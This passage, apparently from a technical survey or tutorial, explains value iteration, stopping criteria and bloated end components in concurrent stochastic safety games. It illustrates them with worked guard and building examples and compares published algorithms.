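So if all end components lie in the hazard or the core, the fixed point is unique and updates from above converge to h. Grobelna and colleagues prove this for concurrent games. The ship example meets the condition because every voyage from the bay soon ends in the harbour or in a wreck. The guard game fails it because the start state is an end component by itself. When the attacker lurks and the guard holds, play stays in that state, so the update keeps the bound's whole excess of 1/2.

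### Stopping when the estimates barely change

Many programs don't compute an upper bound. They run value iteration from below and stop when two successive estimates differ by less than some tolerance. This rule doesn't guarantee that the final estimate is close to the true risk, and any error is an underestimate, which makes the system look safer than it is.

Suppose a machine keeps running in each step with probability 0.999999, and otherwise either fails or shuts down safely, with equal probability. It will eventually do one or the other, so its hazard value is 1/2. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is smaller than a tolerance of one in a million, so a program using that tolerance stops here and reports a risk of one in two million.

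A smaller tolerance would fix this example, but any smaller tolerance would also fail if we made the machine run long enough. The problem can also occur without tiny probabilities. In the older snowball game, where a strike against a holding guard always succeeds, the update replaces x with 1/(2 − x), and the estimates rise through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards the true value of 1. The 1,000th update changes the estimate by less than one in a million, but the remaining error is about one in a thousand.

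The same rule would stop after one update if applied to the upper bound of the guard game, since the bound doesn't change, and it would report a risk of 1. A reliable stopping rule has to compare the estimate with a bound on the other side of the true value.

### How many updates the worst games need

One could also try to work out in advance how many updates are enough, but in concurrent games that number can grow doubly exponentially with the number of undecided positions. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) found in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* that a game with N such positions and m actions per player in each needs 2^(m^Θ(N)) updates in the worst case, where Θ(N) means that the exponent of m grows in proportion to N.

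Their hard examples are guessing games called Purgatory, which the Purgatory Duel from the first section builds on. The guessing rules are the same as in the Duel, but here the adversary is always the guesser, and it needs N correct guesses in a row at numbers from 1 to m. With N = 1 and m = 2, this is the snowball game, where guessing 1 means lurking and guessing 2 means striking.

The hazard value is 1 in every Purgatory game, because a patient adversary can get through with probability as close to 1 as it likes. But the estimate after T updates is the value of the game limited to T rounds, and an adversary with a deadline has to take risks. Hansen and colleagues show that with N positions (N even) and m numbers, the estimate for the initial position is still at most 3/m^(N/2) after any number of updates below 2^(m^(N/2)). With four positions and ten numbers, it is still at most 0.03 after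 10^30 updates. Even a game with a single position can need exponentially many updates. With ten numbers, getting within 0.1 of the true value takes at least 36 million.

Their upper bound on the number of updates depends on the patience of the adversary's strategies. Suppose the adversary has a nearly optimal strategy with patience ℓ. These games have no chance moves, so from any position where the hazard can still be reached, the strategy reaches it within N rounds with probability at least 1/ℓ^N. After kNℓ^N rounds, the probability that the game is still undecided is at most e^(−k). The number of updates is therefore large only if ℓ is large, but ℓ may have to be doubly exponential.

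Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a strategy for the adversary and computes the controller's best reply, has the same worst case. Hansen and colleagues ran it on the Purgatory game with seven positions and two numbers. The estimate was 0.013 after one iteration, 0.102 after a thousand and 0.248 after a hundred million, when the computer's arithmetic became too imprecise to continue. Value iteration does no better, because its estimate never exceeds strategy iteration's after the same number of steps.

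Grobelna and colleagues point out that an upper bound would not make these games faster to solve. It equals the true value of 1 from the start, and the lower bound still needs all those updates to reach it. But an upper bound can let a program stop early in games that are easier than the worst case. A program that relies on the worst-case count always runs for a doubly exponential number of steps, even on the guard game, where 20 updates bring the lower bound within 0.0002 of the answer. Grobelna and colleagues also mention a newer algorithm whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of states, though nobody has yet compared the two in practice.

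### Merging end components when only one player chooses

Researchers first repaired the upper bound for Markov decision processes. The bound needs no repair if only the controller makes choices, because the controller can stay for ever in any end component outside the hazard. Such an end component therefore belongs to the core, where the upper bound is 0 from the start.

The difficulty arises if only the adversary chooses. For example, an attacker in a building can walk between the cellar and the attic as often as it likes. A break-in succeeds with probability 0.4 from the cellar and 0.8 from the attic, and a failed attempt ends in capture. Both rooms have hazard value 0.8, because an attacker in the cellar can go upstairs first. But if both upper bounds start at 1, walking to the other room has a higher bound than breaking in from either room, so each room's bound keeps the other's at 1.

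The solution is to collapse the end component. When the adversary alone controls the moves, it can get from any state in the component to any other with probability 1, so all of these states have the same hazard value. The algorithm merges them into one state and keeps only the actions that can lead out. In the example, these are the two break-ins, and the next update gives 0.8. According to *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019), two approaches from 2014 use this idea. One collapses end components as it finds them, and the other, interval iteration, collapses them before the updates begin.

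### Deflating end components in turn-based games

Now suppose there is a landing between the two rooms, where a guard decides which room the attacker enters next. The guard always chooses the cellar. An attacker who keeps returning to the landing achieves nothing, so it has to try the break-in from the cellar. The landing and the cellar therefore have hazard value 0.4, and only the attic has 0.8.

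The three states still form one end component, since the two players together could keep play moving among them forever. Merging them would give all three the value 0.8. This is a valid upper bound, but it is twice the true risk in the cellar, and at λ = 0.5 it would wrongly exclude two of the three states from the safe region.

In 2018, Kelmendi, Krämer, Křetínský and Weininger published a method that keeps the states separate and lowers their bounds instead, followed by a journal version in 2022. As Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) summarise it in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, the algorithm looks for simple end components, which are end components whose states all have the same value. It then deflates each one by lowering the upper bounds inside it to the best exit, which is the highest estimate among the adversary's actions that lead out.

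The true values are unknown during the computation, so the algorithm uses the lower bound to guess which end components are simple. In the building, one update of the lower bound gives 0.4 for the cellar and 0.8 for the attic, so the cellar seems to be the guard's best choice. The algorithm temporarily ignores the guard's other option. This leaves an end component consisting of the landing and the cellar, whose only exit is the break-in at 0.4. The upper bounds for both drop to 0.4.

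A wrong early guess may delay convergence, but it can't make the upper bound too low. In a turn-based game, the controller can always stay inside an end component, so play leaves only through the adversary's exits. No state inside can then have a higher hazard value than the adversary's best exit.

### Two other methods for turn-based games

Finding end components repeatedly takes time, and a large game may have thousands of them. The widest-path method of Phalakarn and colleagues avoids this search. It gives each action a width, the average of the current upper bounds over the action's possible successors. A path that reaches the hazard is as wide as its narrowest action, and a path that never reaches the hazard has width 0. The new upper bound of a state is the width of the widest path the adversary can secure from that state if it also chooses the outcome of every chance move.

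In the building, walking has width 1 and the two break-ins have widths 0.4 and 0.8. An attacker who only walks gains nothing from the width of 1, because a path that circles forever has width 0. From the cellar, the attacker must eventually use a break-in, and the guard ensures that it is the one with width 0.4. If the upper bound for capture is already 0, one pass gives the correct values for all three places. An algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm computes the widths. Phalakarn and colleagues prove that repeating the pass converges to h in every turn-based game.

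Sound value iteration addresses another weakness of ordinary value iteration, which converges slowly when play is likely to return to the same states. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a system, similar to the machine above, that continues with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and shuts down safely with probability 0.01. After n updates the ordinary bounds are 0.98^n apart, and Azeem and colleagues report that reaching a precision of one in a million takes 682 iterations.

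Sound value iteration records two probabilities for each state: reach, the probability of entering the hazard within k steps, and stay, the probability of still being undecided after k steps. If the riskiest undecided state always led back to itself after k steps, its total risk would be the geometric series

reach + stay · reach + stay² · reach + … = reach / (1 − stay).

The largest value of this expression over all undecided states is an upper bound on their risk, and the smallest is a lower bound. For the machine, both bounds are 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5 after one iteration, so this is the exact risk.

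The formula fails if stay equals 1, which happens when play circles in an end component. Azeem and colleagues extend the method to turn-based games and to systems with end components, but the earlier repairs do not apply directly. Sound value iteration has no explicit upper bound for each state that could be deflated, and even simple end components are too coarse, so the algorithm must use smaller parts. Azeem and colleagues stress that their contribution is the proof that this can be done, and they do not claim to have the fastest tool.

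Phalakarn and colleagues compared six algorithms on a laptop, with a precision of one in a million and a limit of ten minutes per game. The table gives running times in seconds for some of the games, with a dash where the algorithm ran out of time.

| Game (size) | Deflating | PET2 | Optimistic | Sound | Widest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud (7) | – | – | 19.2 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| investors (2, 40) | 166.6 | 86.4 | 200.2 | 346.5 | 271.3 |
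| hallway human (10 × 10) | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 | – |
| BigMec (10,000) | – | 18.7 | 33.0 | – | 35.3 |
| manyECs (10,000) | – | 108.6 | – | – | 30.6 |
| ECchain (10,000) | – | – | 64.7 | 393.3 | 22.7 |

PET2 is a heavily optimised tool that also uses deflation but explores only part of the game. Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound slightly above the lower one and checks that a Bellman update does not raise it. A function that passes this check is an inductive bound, and a later section uses such bounds as certificates.

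No algorithm is fastest on every game. The widest-path method is strongest on games with many end components, but the research group behind it also designed manyECs and ECchain, the latter specifically to make the lower bound converge slowly. The method's result on cloud, a game from earlier work by others, is better evidence that it is useful. However, it did not finish the hallway game, which every end-component method solved in about 12 seconds or less. Much of PET2's speed probably comes from engineering that the widest-path prototype lacks, so the comparison reflects the current programs more than the underlying ideas. The sixth algorithm, an older widest-path method, uses the lower bound to decide which of the controller's actions to ignore. On ECchain it took 48.5 seconds, about twice as long as its successor, because it had to wait for the lower bound.

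The fixed-point problem gets worse for objectives that depend on what happens infinitely often. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gives the first bounded value iteration for turn-based stochastic parity games. Every state in such a game has a number called its priority, and the first player wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A safety game is the special case where the hazard has priority 1 and all other states have priority 0. The winning probability in a parity game is a fixed point of the Bellman update, but in general it is neither the least nor the greatest, so both the lower and the upper bound can get stuck. The method corrects both bounds by repeatedly computing where each player could win with probability 1 in a smaller game derived from the current bounds.

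### What changes when both players move at once

None of this repairs the guard game, because its end component is a single state and there is nothing to merge. Collapsing would also remove the actions that keep play inside, and here the only candidate for removal is lurking. The upper bound stays at 1 if we keep lurking. If we remove it, the attacker can only strike, so the guard always searches and the computed risk is 0, although the true risk is 1/2.

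The difficulty is that whether an action is an exit depends on an opponent's move that the attacker cannot see. In the guard game, lurking keeps play in the start state if the guard holds and ends the game if the guard searches. In a turn-based game, by contrast, one player chooses the action, and that choice alone determines whether play might leave the end component.

One might respond by looking at local strategies instead of single actions. Striking with any positive probability ε gives play a chance of leaving whatever the guard does, so every such strategy counts as leaving. With the upper bound at 1, it secures

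min(1 − ε, 1 − ε/3) = 1 − ε,

where the first number is the result against a searching guard and the second against a holding one. As ε shrinks, this approaches 1. The best exit, defined as the supremum over all leaving strategies, is therefore 1, and lowering the bound to the best exit changes nothing. The limit of these leaving strategies is to lurk with certainty, which is not a leaving strategy at all.

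Simple end components have the same problem. The turn-based method relies on the adversary having an optimal strategy that uses definite exits. In a concurrent game, the adversary may have no optimal strategy, only a sequence of better and better strategies that leave the component with smaller and smaller probability.

### Two stopping rules that failed

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed the first stopping rule for concurrent games in 2009, but it contained a mistake that could not be repaired. Its supposed upper bound could fall below the true hazard value, so it could not certify safety. Grobelna and colleagues analyse a counterexample with two neighbouring states that both have a hazard value of 0.6. The rule correctly gives 0.6 for one of them, but for the other it gives 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which is the value of a different state in the game. The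 error is small, but if the accepted risk level is λ = 0.59, an engineer who relied on this bound would certify the second state as safe although its risk is too high.

Eisentraut and colleagues tried again in 2019. Their algorithm combines Bellman updates with the following deflation step, which it applies to every maximal end component:

1. In each state, consider the adversary's local strategies that have a positive chance of leaving whatever the controller does, and that never use an action certain to stay inside.
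2. Compute the highest estimate that these strategies can secure in any state of the component. This is the best exit.
3. Lower every upper bound in the component that exceeds the best exit.
4. Remove the states from which the adversary can force play to a state with the best exit, and repeat the steps on the remaining states.

Eisentraut and colleagues banned staying actions in step 1 to prevent the trouble that rare exits can cause. The ban works in the building without a guard. Without it, an attacker who almost always walked between the rooms and very rarely broke in would secure nearly 1 under the initial bounds. Walking is certain to stay inside, so the ban rules it out and leaves only the break-ins, which give the correct best exit value of 0.8. The algorithm also works on the example in their paper, where one deflation lowers the bounds of two states from 1 to their true value of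 0.4.

The ban does not cover lurking, because a search by the guard would end the game. In the guard game, the algorithm therefore accepts every strategy that strikes with a small positive probability, wrongly computes a best exit of 1 and leaves the upper bound unchanged. Grobelna and colleagues present a counterexample in which the same error keeps the bound from ever coming down, so the published proof that the bounds converge is wrong.

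For an engineer, this failure is less serious than the one in 2009, because a bound that stays too high withholds a certificate from a safe state, while a bound that is too low certifies an unsafe one. But the algorithm may never finish, so it still lacks a reliable stopping rule. The repair that Grobelna and colleagues published in 2025 evaluates each exit only against the replies the controller would use to keep play inside. In the guard game that reply is to hold, and a strike against a holding guard is worth 2/3 under the initial bounds, which is less than 1.

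## Bloated end components: where the bound is too high

An upper bound gets stuck above the true value when the estimates in a cycle stay high only because they are computed from one another. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) calls this an "illusion".

An algorithm has to find such bounds before it can lower them. Some end components do not cause this problem, even when both players move at once, so identifying end components is not enough. Grobelna and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks what the adversary would choose inside the end component if the current estimates were right.

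### Leaving and staying

Take a set T of states and a state s in T. Let α be a local strategy of the adversary in s, and κ a local strategy of the controller. The probability that the next state lies outside T is

ℓ(α, κ) = Σ_a Σ_b α(a) · κ(b) · Σ_{t ∉ T} δ(s, a, b)(t),

where a runs over the adversary's actions, b over the controller's, and δ(s, a, b)(t) is again the probability of moving to t. The adversary's strategy α is

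- leaving if ℓ(α, κ) > 0 for every κ,
- staying if ℓ(α, κ) = 0 for every κ,
- non-leaving if ℓ(α, κ) = 0 for at least one κ.

Suppose T contains no hazard states. Against a staying strategy, the controller is safe this round whatever it does. Against a non-leaving strategy, it has at least one reply that is certain to keep it safe this round. Against a leaving strategy, every reply carries some chance that play leaves T. Leaving need not harm the controller, because play may move to a safe state, but a controller that repeatedly faces such a strategy cannot count on staying in T forever.

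Every local strategy is either leaving or non-leaving, but it can easily be neither leaving nor staying. In the guard game, let T be the start state alone, and suppose the attacker strikes with probability p and the guard searches with probability q. A search always ends the play, and a strike against a holding guard ends it with probability 2/3, so

ℓ = q + (1 − q) · 2p/3.

If p is positive, ℓ is positive for every q, so any strategy that sometimes strikes is leaving. If p = 0, then ℓ = q, so lurking is non-leaving because the guard can hold, but it isn't staying because the guard can also search. The attacker therefore has no staying strategy.

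The definitions apply to whole local strategies rather than single actions because a mixture of two non-leaving actions can be leaving. Suppose an attacker tries the north or the south door of a building while a guard watches one of them. If they pick the same door, nothing happens, and if they pick different doors, the attacker gets in. Each of the attacker's actions is non-leaving on its own, since the guard may be watching that door. But an attacker who tosses a coin to choose the door gets in with probability 1/2 whatever the guard does, so the mixture is leaving. Eisentraut and colleagues based their notion of leaving on actions, which Grobelna and colleagues reject as incorrect.

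### When waiting looks better than every exit

Let u be the current estimates, for example the upper bound after some number of updates. A local strategy α secures the amount

g_u(α) = min_b Σ_a α(a) Σ_t δ(s, a, b)(t) · u(t).

If the estimates for the next states are right, g_u(α) is the hazard probability that α guarantees the adversary. We only need to take the minimum over the controller's single actions, because a mixed reply averages their results. The Bellman update sets the new estimate for s to the largest g_u(α) over all α.

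Weak dominance compares two sets of local strategies. A set A dominates a set B under the estimates u if A contains a strategy α with

g_u(β) < g_u(α) for every β in B.

If B is the set of leaving strategies, waiting looks strictly better to the adversary than every strategy in B. The comparison covers only what each strategy guarantees, so a strategy in B may still do better than α against a particular reply.

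It might seem simpler to compare α with the supremum of g_u over B. The guard game shows why this would not work. Let x be the estimate for the start state, with x above 1/2. An attacker who strikes with probability p secures

min(1 − p, x − p(2x − 1)/3),

where the first number is the result against a search and the second the result against a hold. Lurking secures x. For every positive p the second number is smaller than x, so every leaving strategy does worse than lurking. As p shrinks, however, the guarantee climbs back towards x, as it did in the previous section for x = 1, so the supremum over all leaving strategies equals what lurking secures.

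Comparing suprema would therefore give a tie and miss the problem at the start state. Checking the strict inequality separately for each β detects it, because no single leaving strategy attains the supremum. The difference would not matter in a turn-based game, where the best exit is always a specific action.

### Hazardous strategies

Fix an end component T and estimates u. A local strategy α of the adversary in a state s of T is hazardous if it meets three conditions:

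1. It is optimal under u, so no local strategy in s secures more.
2. It is non-leaving.
3. It dominates the leaving strategies, so g_u(β) < g_u(α) for every leaving β.

The first condition means that the Bellman update bases the new estimate for s on what α secures. The second means that the controller can answer α without any immediate risk. The third rules out any adversary strategy that secures just as much but sometimes forces play out of T. Together, the conditions describe a state where the estimate depends on a threat that the adversary, according to that same estimate, would prefer not to carry out.

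A state has a hazardous strategy exactly when none of the adversary's optimal local strategies is leaving. If an optimal strategy is leaving, no strategy secures strictly more than it, so the third condition fails for every α. If no optimal strategy is leaving, each optimal strategy secures more than every leaving one, so all the optimal strategies are hazardous.

In the guard game, lurking is hazardous at every estimate x above 1/2, because it secures x and allows the guard to hold, while any strategy that sometimes strikes secures less. Against a guard who holds, striking is worse by p(2x − 1)/3, which shrinks as x falls and reaches zero at the true value of 1/2. The preference for lurking therefore comes from the estimate. An attacker who believed the site would fall with probability 0.8 if play continued would have little reason to strike now.

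### The definition of a bloated end component

An end component T is a bloated end component (BEC) under the estimates u if

- T contains no state of the hazard and none of the sure-safe core, and
- the adversary has a hazardous local strategy in every state of T.

The controller's computed risk may be too high in a BEC T. From any state in T, the controller can keep play in T for another round if the adversary makes its best choice under u, and rounds spent in T never harm the controller. The first requirement excludes the hazard and the core because their estimates, 1 and 0 respectively, are already correct.

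In the guard game with the upper bound at 1, the start state forms a BEC by itself. It is an end component, it lies outside the hazard and the core, and lurking is hazardous there.

Kelmendi and colleagues used the name earlier for turn-based games, with a definition based on the value of the exits. A test that checks only whether the estimate lies above the value of the best exit would miss the guard game, for the same reason that a comparison of suprema would.

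A BEC can also occur where the bound is right because, as Grobelna and colleagues point out, the dominance can hold at the true value too. In the older snowball game, for example, a strike against a holding guard always succeeds. The hazard value is 1, so the initial upper bound is exact. Yet an attacker who strikes with probability p secures only 1 − p, while lurking secures 1 under that bound. The start state is therefore a BEC, and any method that lowered its bound would make the site look safer than it is. An algorithm that finds a BEC still has to work out how far the bound can come down, if at all.

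### Trapping strategies

The controller has a counterpart to the hazardous strategies. A local strategy κ of the controller is trapping in a state s of T if it is optimal for the controller under u and

ℓ(α, κ) = 0 for every hazardous α in s.

According to the estimates, the controller loses nothing by playing κ, which keeps play inside T as long as the adversary uses only hazardous strategies. If the controller plays κ and the adversary plays hazardous strategies in every state of T, play stays in T forever and the hazard never occurs, but the bound on the risk may still be 1.

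In the guard game, holding is trapping, but it isn't the only optimal strategy when the upper bound is 1. Searching and holding then both give an estimated risk of 1 against an attacker who lurks, so no guard strategy can bring the attacker's best result below 1, and all of them count as optimal. But lurking is the attacker's only hazardous strategy, and against it the guard must hold with certainty to keep play inside, because any positive probability of searching gives play a chance of leaving. If the upper bound were 0.8, holding would also be the only optimal strategy, because searching with probability q would raise the risk against a lurking attacker from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2q.

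The definition of a BEC requires hazardous strategies but does not require trapping ones, and a BEC may contain states where no trapping strategy exists. In the earlier example of the building, an attacker walks between a cellar and an attic by way of a landing, where a guard decides which room comes next. A break-in succeeds with probability 0.4 from the cellar and 0.8 from the attic. Suppose the guard on the landing can also call the police, who catch the attacker with probability 0.9 and come too late with probability 0.1, in which case the hazard occurs.

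Before the first update, the upper bound is 1 in all three states. In both rooms, walking secures 1 and beats every strategy that includes a break-in. On the landing, the attacker has no choice and the guard could send the attacker to one of the rooms. The attacker's only local strategy there is therefore non-leaving, and the third condition holds trivially because there is no leaving strategy. The three states form a BEC. However, the guard's only optimal choice is to call the police, because that lowers the estimate to 0.1, and this choice takes play out of the set.

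### An end component that does no harm

Grobelna and colleagues modify the guard game to show that an end component need not block convergence. They swap the outcomes of striking and lurking when the guard searches, so a search now catches an attacker who lurks but leaves the post open to one who strikes. The outcomes when the guard holds are unchanged. The table gives the hazard probability after each pair of actions if the estimate for the start state is 1.

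| | Guard searches | Guard holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original game: attacker strikes | 0 | 2/3 |
| Original game: attacker lurks | 1 | 1 |
| Modified game: attacker strikes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Modified game: attacker lurks | 0 | 1 |

The true hazard value is still 1/2. A guard who always holds limits the attacker to 1/2, as before. An attacker who always strikes guarantees at least 1/2, because a strike succeeds at once if the guard searches and leads to the hazard or capture with equal probability if the guard holds. The start state is still an end component, because play stays there for ever if the attacker lurks and the guard holds.

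In the modified game, however, lurking secures nothing, since a search would end the attack. With the estimate at 1, an attacker who strikes with probability p gets p against a search and 1 − p/3 against a hold. The two are equal at p = 3/4, so the update lowers the bound to 3/4. For any estimate x from 1/2 to 1, the same calculation gives

new estimate = 3x / (2(1 + x)).

From below, striking with certainty is best and the update replaces x with (1 + x)/3. The two bounds then develop as follows.

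| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.498 | 0.535 |

Both converge to 0.5. At a risk level of λ = 0.6, the third update certifies the start state as safe, whereas plain updates never do so in the original game. Grobelna and colleagues give 2/3 and 5/9 as the first two upper bounds. These values assume an attacker who always strikes. An attacker who randomizes can secure slightly more under the same estimates, but the limit is the same.

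The two games have the same end component and the same value, so the difference must come from the attacker's incentives. In the original game, lurking is safe for the attacker because a search would help it and a hold returns the play to the start state, with its inflated estimate. In the modified game, the attacker would also like to return to the start state at an estimate of 1, but it has to strike often enough to deter a search. At the first update, its optimal strategy is to strike with probability 3/4. A strike against a holding guard ends the play with probability 2/3, so even if the guard holds, the play ends in that round with probability 1/2. Half of the new estimate's weight therefore falls on the hazard and capture, whose values are known exactly, and the bound decreases.

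At every estimate from 1/2 to 1, the attacker's optimal strategy is to leave, so the state has no hazardous strategy and never becomes a BEC.

### Every stuck bound has a bloated end component

The main theorem about BECs shows that the definition catches all the harmful end components. Grobelna and colleagues prove that if repeated Bellman updates from above converge to a limit U* that is larger than h in at least one state, then some set of states is a BEC under the estimates U*.

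The proof builds on the previous section's argument that a stuck bound requires an end component. Let X be the set of states where the gap U* − h is largest. In every state of X, let the controller play a local strategy κ that is optimal for the true values h. By that argument, an adversary strategy that is optimal for U* cannot lower the expected gap against κ, so play stays in X.

An adversary strategy that is leaving with respect to X forces play out of X with positive probability. Against κ, it has a positive chance of reaching a state with a smaller gap, so it lowers the expected gap and is strictly worse for the adversary than a strategy that is optimal for U*. This gives the dominance that a hazardous strategy requires.

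X need not be an end component. For example, suppose a path leads the attacker to the start state of the guard game, with no way back. The states on this path inherit the bound of 1 and have a true value of 1/2, so they have the same gap as the start state and belong to X, but play can't return to them. To find the end component, we draw an arrow from a state s to a state t whenever some optimal strategy of the adversary can lead from s to t while the controller plays κ. All arrows stay inside X, and X is finite, so following them eventually leads to a group T of states that can all reach one another and have no arrows leading out of the group. In the example, T contains only the start state.

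This group T is the BEC. It is an end component because its states can reach one another through moves that stay in T. It contains no hazard or core states, because their gap is 0. While the controller plays κ, no optimal strategy of the adversary leads out of T, so none is a leaving strategy. By the short test above, the adversary has a hazardous strategy in every state of T.

The building without the police option provides a check. An upper bound of 0.8 in all three places is a fixed point, since the guard finds the same estimate in both rooms, the attacker in the cellar prefers walking at 0.8 to a break-in at 0.4, and the attacker in the attic can secure 0.8 either way. The true values are 0.4 for the landing and the cellar and 0.8 for the attic. The gap is 0.4 in the first two and 0 in the attic, so X consists of the landing and the cellar, which form a BEC. The attic is not in the BEC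 because a break-in there secures as much as walking.

The reverse direction of the theorem is the useful one for an engineer. If no BEC exists under the limit of the upper bounds, that limit equals the true risk. Any method that corrects every BEC therefore addresses the only obstacle to convergence. The theorem doesn't determine how large the correction should be, and it doesn't imply that every BEC is an obstacle, as the snowball game shows.

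### Bloated at one iteration and not at the next

The rules of the game alone determine whether a set is an end component, but whether it is bloated also depends on the estimates, which change with every update. In the building with the police option, the upper bounds develop as follows under plain Bellman updates.

| Updates | Landing | Cellar | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
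| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

At the start, all three places together form a BEC. After one update, walking to the landing is worth only 0.1 to the attacker, so breaking in is the best choice in both rooms. Breaking in means leaving the three places, so the BEC disappears without any correction. The bounds on the risk in the cellar and the attic are still too high, but the next ordinary update fixes them. Grobelna and colleagues give a similar example, in which three states are bloated at iteration 0 but not at iteration 1.

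A set of states can also become a BEC as the bounds change. Suppose an attacker can wait in a shed or go out into a yard, from which a single break-in attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Both places start with an upper bound of 1, so going out has the same bound as waiting, and the shed is not a BEC. The first update lowers the yard's bound to 0.4 and leaves the shed's at 1. Waiting now has a higher bound than going out, so the shed has become a BEC. A program that searched for BECs only before the first update would miss it, and the shed's bound would stay at 1 forever.

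Kelmendi and colleagues explain why, even in turn-based games, better estimates may never permanently settle which states to merge. Their example has the same shape as the building, except that the two exits can have any values. Suppose the exit from the cellar has the lower value. Its upper bound eventually falls below the lower bound of the exit from the attic. From then on, the guard should certainly send the attacker to the cellar, and a program could merge the landing and the cellar permanently. If the exit from the attic has the lower value, the program could eventually merge the landing and the attic in the same way. But if both exits have exactly the same value and the bounds only approach it in the limit, the program may never learn which case it is in, and can never safely decide on any merger.

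*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) describes the problem as a vicious cycle, since finding the right sets requires the values, which can't be computed without those sets. It therefore groups states only temporarily, according to the current approximations. This gives the first stopping criteria for value iteration in turn-based games where the players compete over a total or long-run average reward. Grobelna and colleagues liken their definition to this approach.

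In the building, the places that form a BEC depend on the current upper bounds. While all bounds are 1, the three places form one BEC. When the bounds have dropped to 0.8, the attic is no longer part of it, and only the landing and the cellar remain. Once the bounds for these two reach 0.4, a break-in from the cellar guarantees as much as walking, and no BEC is left. At a risk level of λ = 0.5, the landing and the cellar are then certified as safe, but the attic is not. The definition identifies the right set at each stage using only the upper bound, provided that the algorithm searches again whenever the bounds change.

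## Finding the maximal bloated end components and lowering the bound

In each round, the algorithm of Grobelna and colleagues applies one Bellman update to the lower bound and one to the upper bound. It then searches for end components that are bloated under the new upper bounds and lowers those bounds inside them. It stops when the lower and upper bounds differ by at most a chosen tolerance ε.

A game can have too many BECs to list. Suppose a building has n rooms, and a guard can send a waiting attacker to any of them or keep the attacker in the same room. If all upper bounds are 1 and a break-in can fail in every room, each non-empty set of rooms is a BEC, so there are 2^n − 1 BECs. The algorithm therefore searches only for the maximal ones, which are not contained in any larger BEC.

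### The search

Maximal BECs never overlap, because the union of two BECs that share a state is also a BEC. The union is an end component because play can pass between the two parts through the shared state. By the test in the previous section, a state has a hazardous strategy exactly when none of the adversary's optimal local strategies is leaving. Adding states to a set can't make a non-leaving strategy leaving, because it can only turn moves that led out into moves that stay inside. Every state in the union therefore still has a hazardous strategy.

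The search runs as follows:

1. Delete the hazard and the sure-safe core, and split the remaining game into its maximal end components.
2. In each component T, test every state for a hazardous strategy with respect to T and the current upper bounds.
3. If every state passes, T is a maximal BEC.
4. Otherwise, drop the states that failed, split the rest of T into maximal end components, and go back to step 2 with each of them.

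Each return to step 2 involves fewer states, so the search ends. It also never loses a BEC. If a BEC lies inside T, all its states pass the test for T, by the argument about adding states, so step 4 drops none of them. Since a BEC is an end component, it then lies entirely inside one of the new components.

The deletion in step 1 matters in the ship example, where the harbour, the bay and the strait form an end component. The harbour belongs to the core, so step 1 deletes it and no end component is left. The search correctly finds nothing, because plain updates already converge there.

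Step 4 may have to run several times. Suppose an attacker can walk freely along a row of three rooms: a cellar, a hall and an attic. A break-in succeeds with probability 0.4 from the cellar and 0.8 from the attic, and all three upper bounds have come down to 0.8. The attic fails the first test, since breaking in there is as good as walking. The hall passes it because both of its neighbours belong to T. Once the attic is removed from T, walking from the hall to the attic counts as leaving and gives the attacker 0.8, so the hall fails too. The cellar remains, but it isn't an end component because the attacker must walk or break in and so can't stay there. The search finds no BEC, and 0.8 is indeed the true hazard value of all three rooms.

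The test for a hazardous strategy takes two linear programs per state. The first computes the value v of the state's matrix game. The second looks for the optimal strategy that is most certain to leave, with ℓ again standing for the probability of leaving T:

maximise m, subject to g_u(α) ≥ v and ℓ(α, b) ≥ m for every controller action b.

The state has a hazardous strategy if the largest possible m is 0. In the guard game with an upper bound above 1/2, lurking is the only optimal strategy. If the guard holds, the probability of leaving is 0, so m = 0. When the upper bound is exactly 1/2, tossing a coin between striking and lurking is also optimal. With this strategy, the play leaves with probability at least 1/3 whatever the guard does, so m = 1/3 and there is no longer a BEC.

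### What an exit is worth

To lower the bounds in a BEC, the algorithm must calculate how much the adversary can get by leaving. Grobelna and colleagues take the idea of a best exit from Kelmendi and colleagues' method for turn-based games. In a concurrent game, however, an exit's value depends on the controller's simultaneous move, so they compute it from a separate one-round game, the exiting sub-game.

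In the exiting sub-game at a state s of T, the controller may use only trapping local strategies. The adversary may use only actions that give play some chance of leaving T against the controller's strategy. The exit value of s is the lowest expected estimate to which the controller can hold the adversary:

e(s) = min_κ max_a Σ_b κ(b) Σ_t δ(s, a, b)(t) · u(t).

Here κ ranges over the trapping strategies and a over the actions that can lead out of T against κ. If there is no such action, e(s) is 0. The best exit value of T is the largest e(s) over all states s in T.

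Both restrictions are necessary in the guard game. Let x be the upper bound at the start state, with x above 1/2. If the guard were free to search, a strike would be worth nothing, and an attacker would need to mix in a lot of lurking. If the attacker were free to mix in lurking, it could strike very rarely and secure nearly x, which is how the 2019 method failed. With both restrictions in place, the guard holds and the attacker strikes, so

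e = (1 + x)/3.

At x = 1 this is 2/3.

The sub-game needs an extra rule for states without a trapping strategy, such as the landing from which the guard can call the police. In these states, the controller's best choice under the current estimates takes play out of T. It is safe to use the value of the ordinary matrix game as the exit value, which is 0.1 for the landing.

### Why the best exit caps the risk

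The central lemma is that no state in T has a hazard value above the best exit value of T. So if the best exit value is at most λ, all of T lies in the safe region at level λ.

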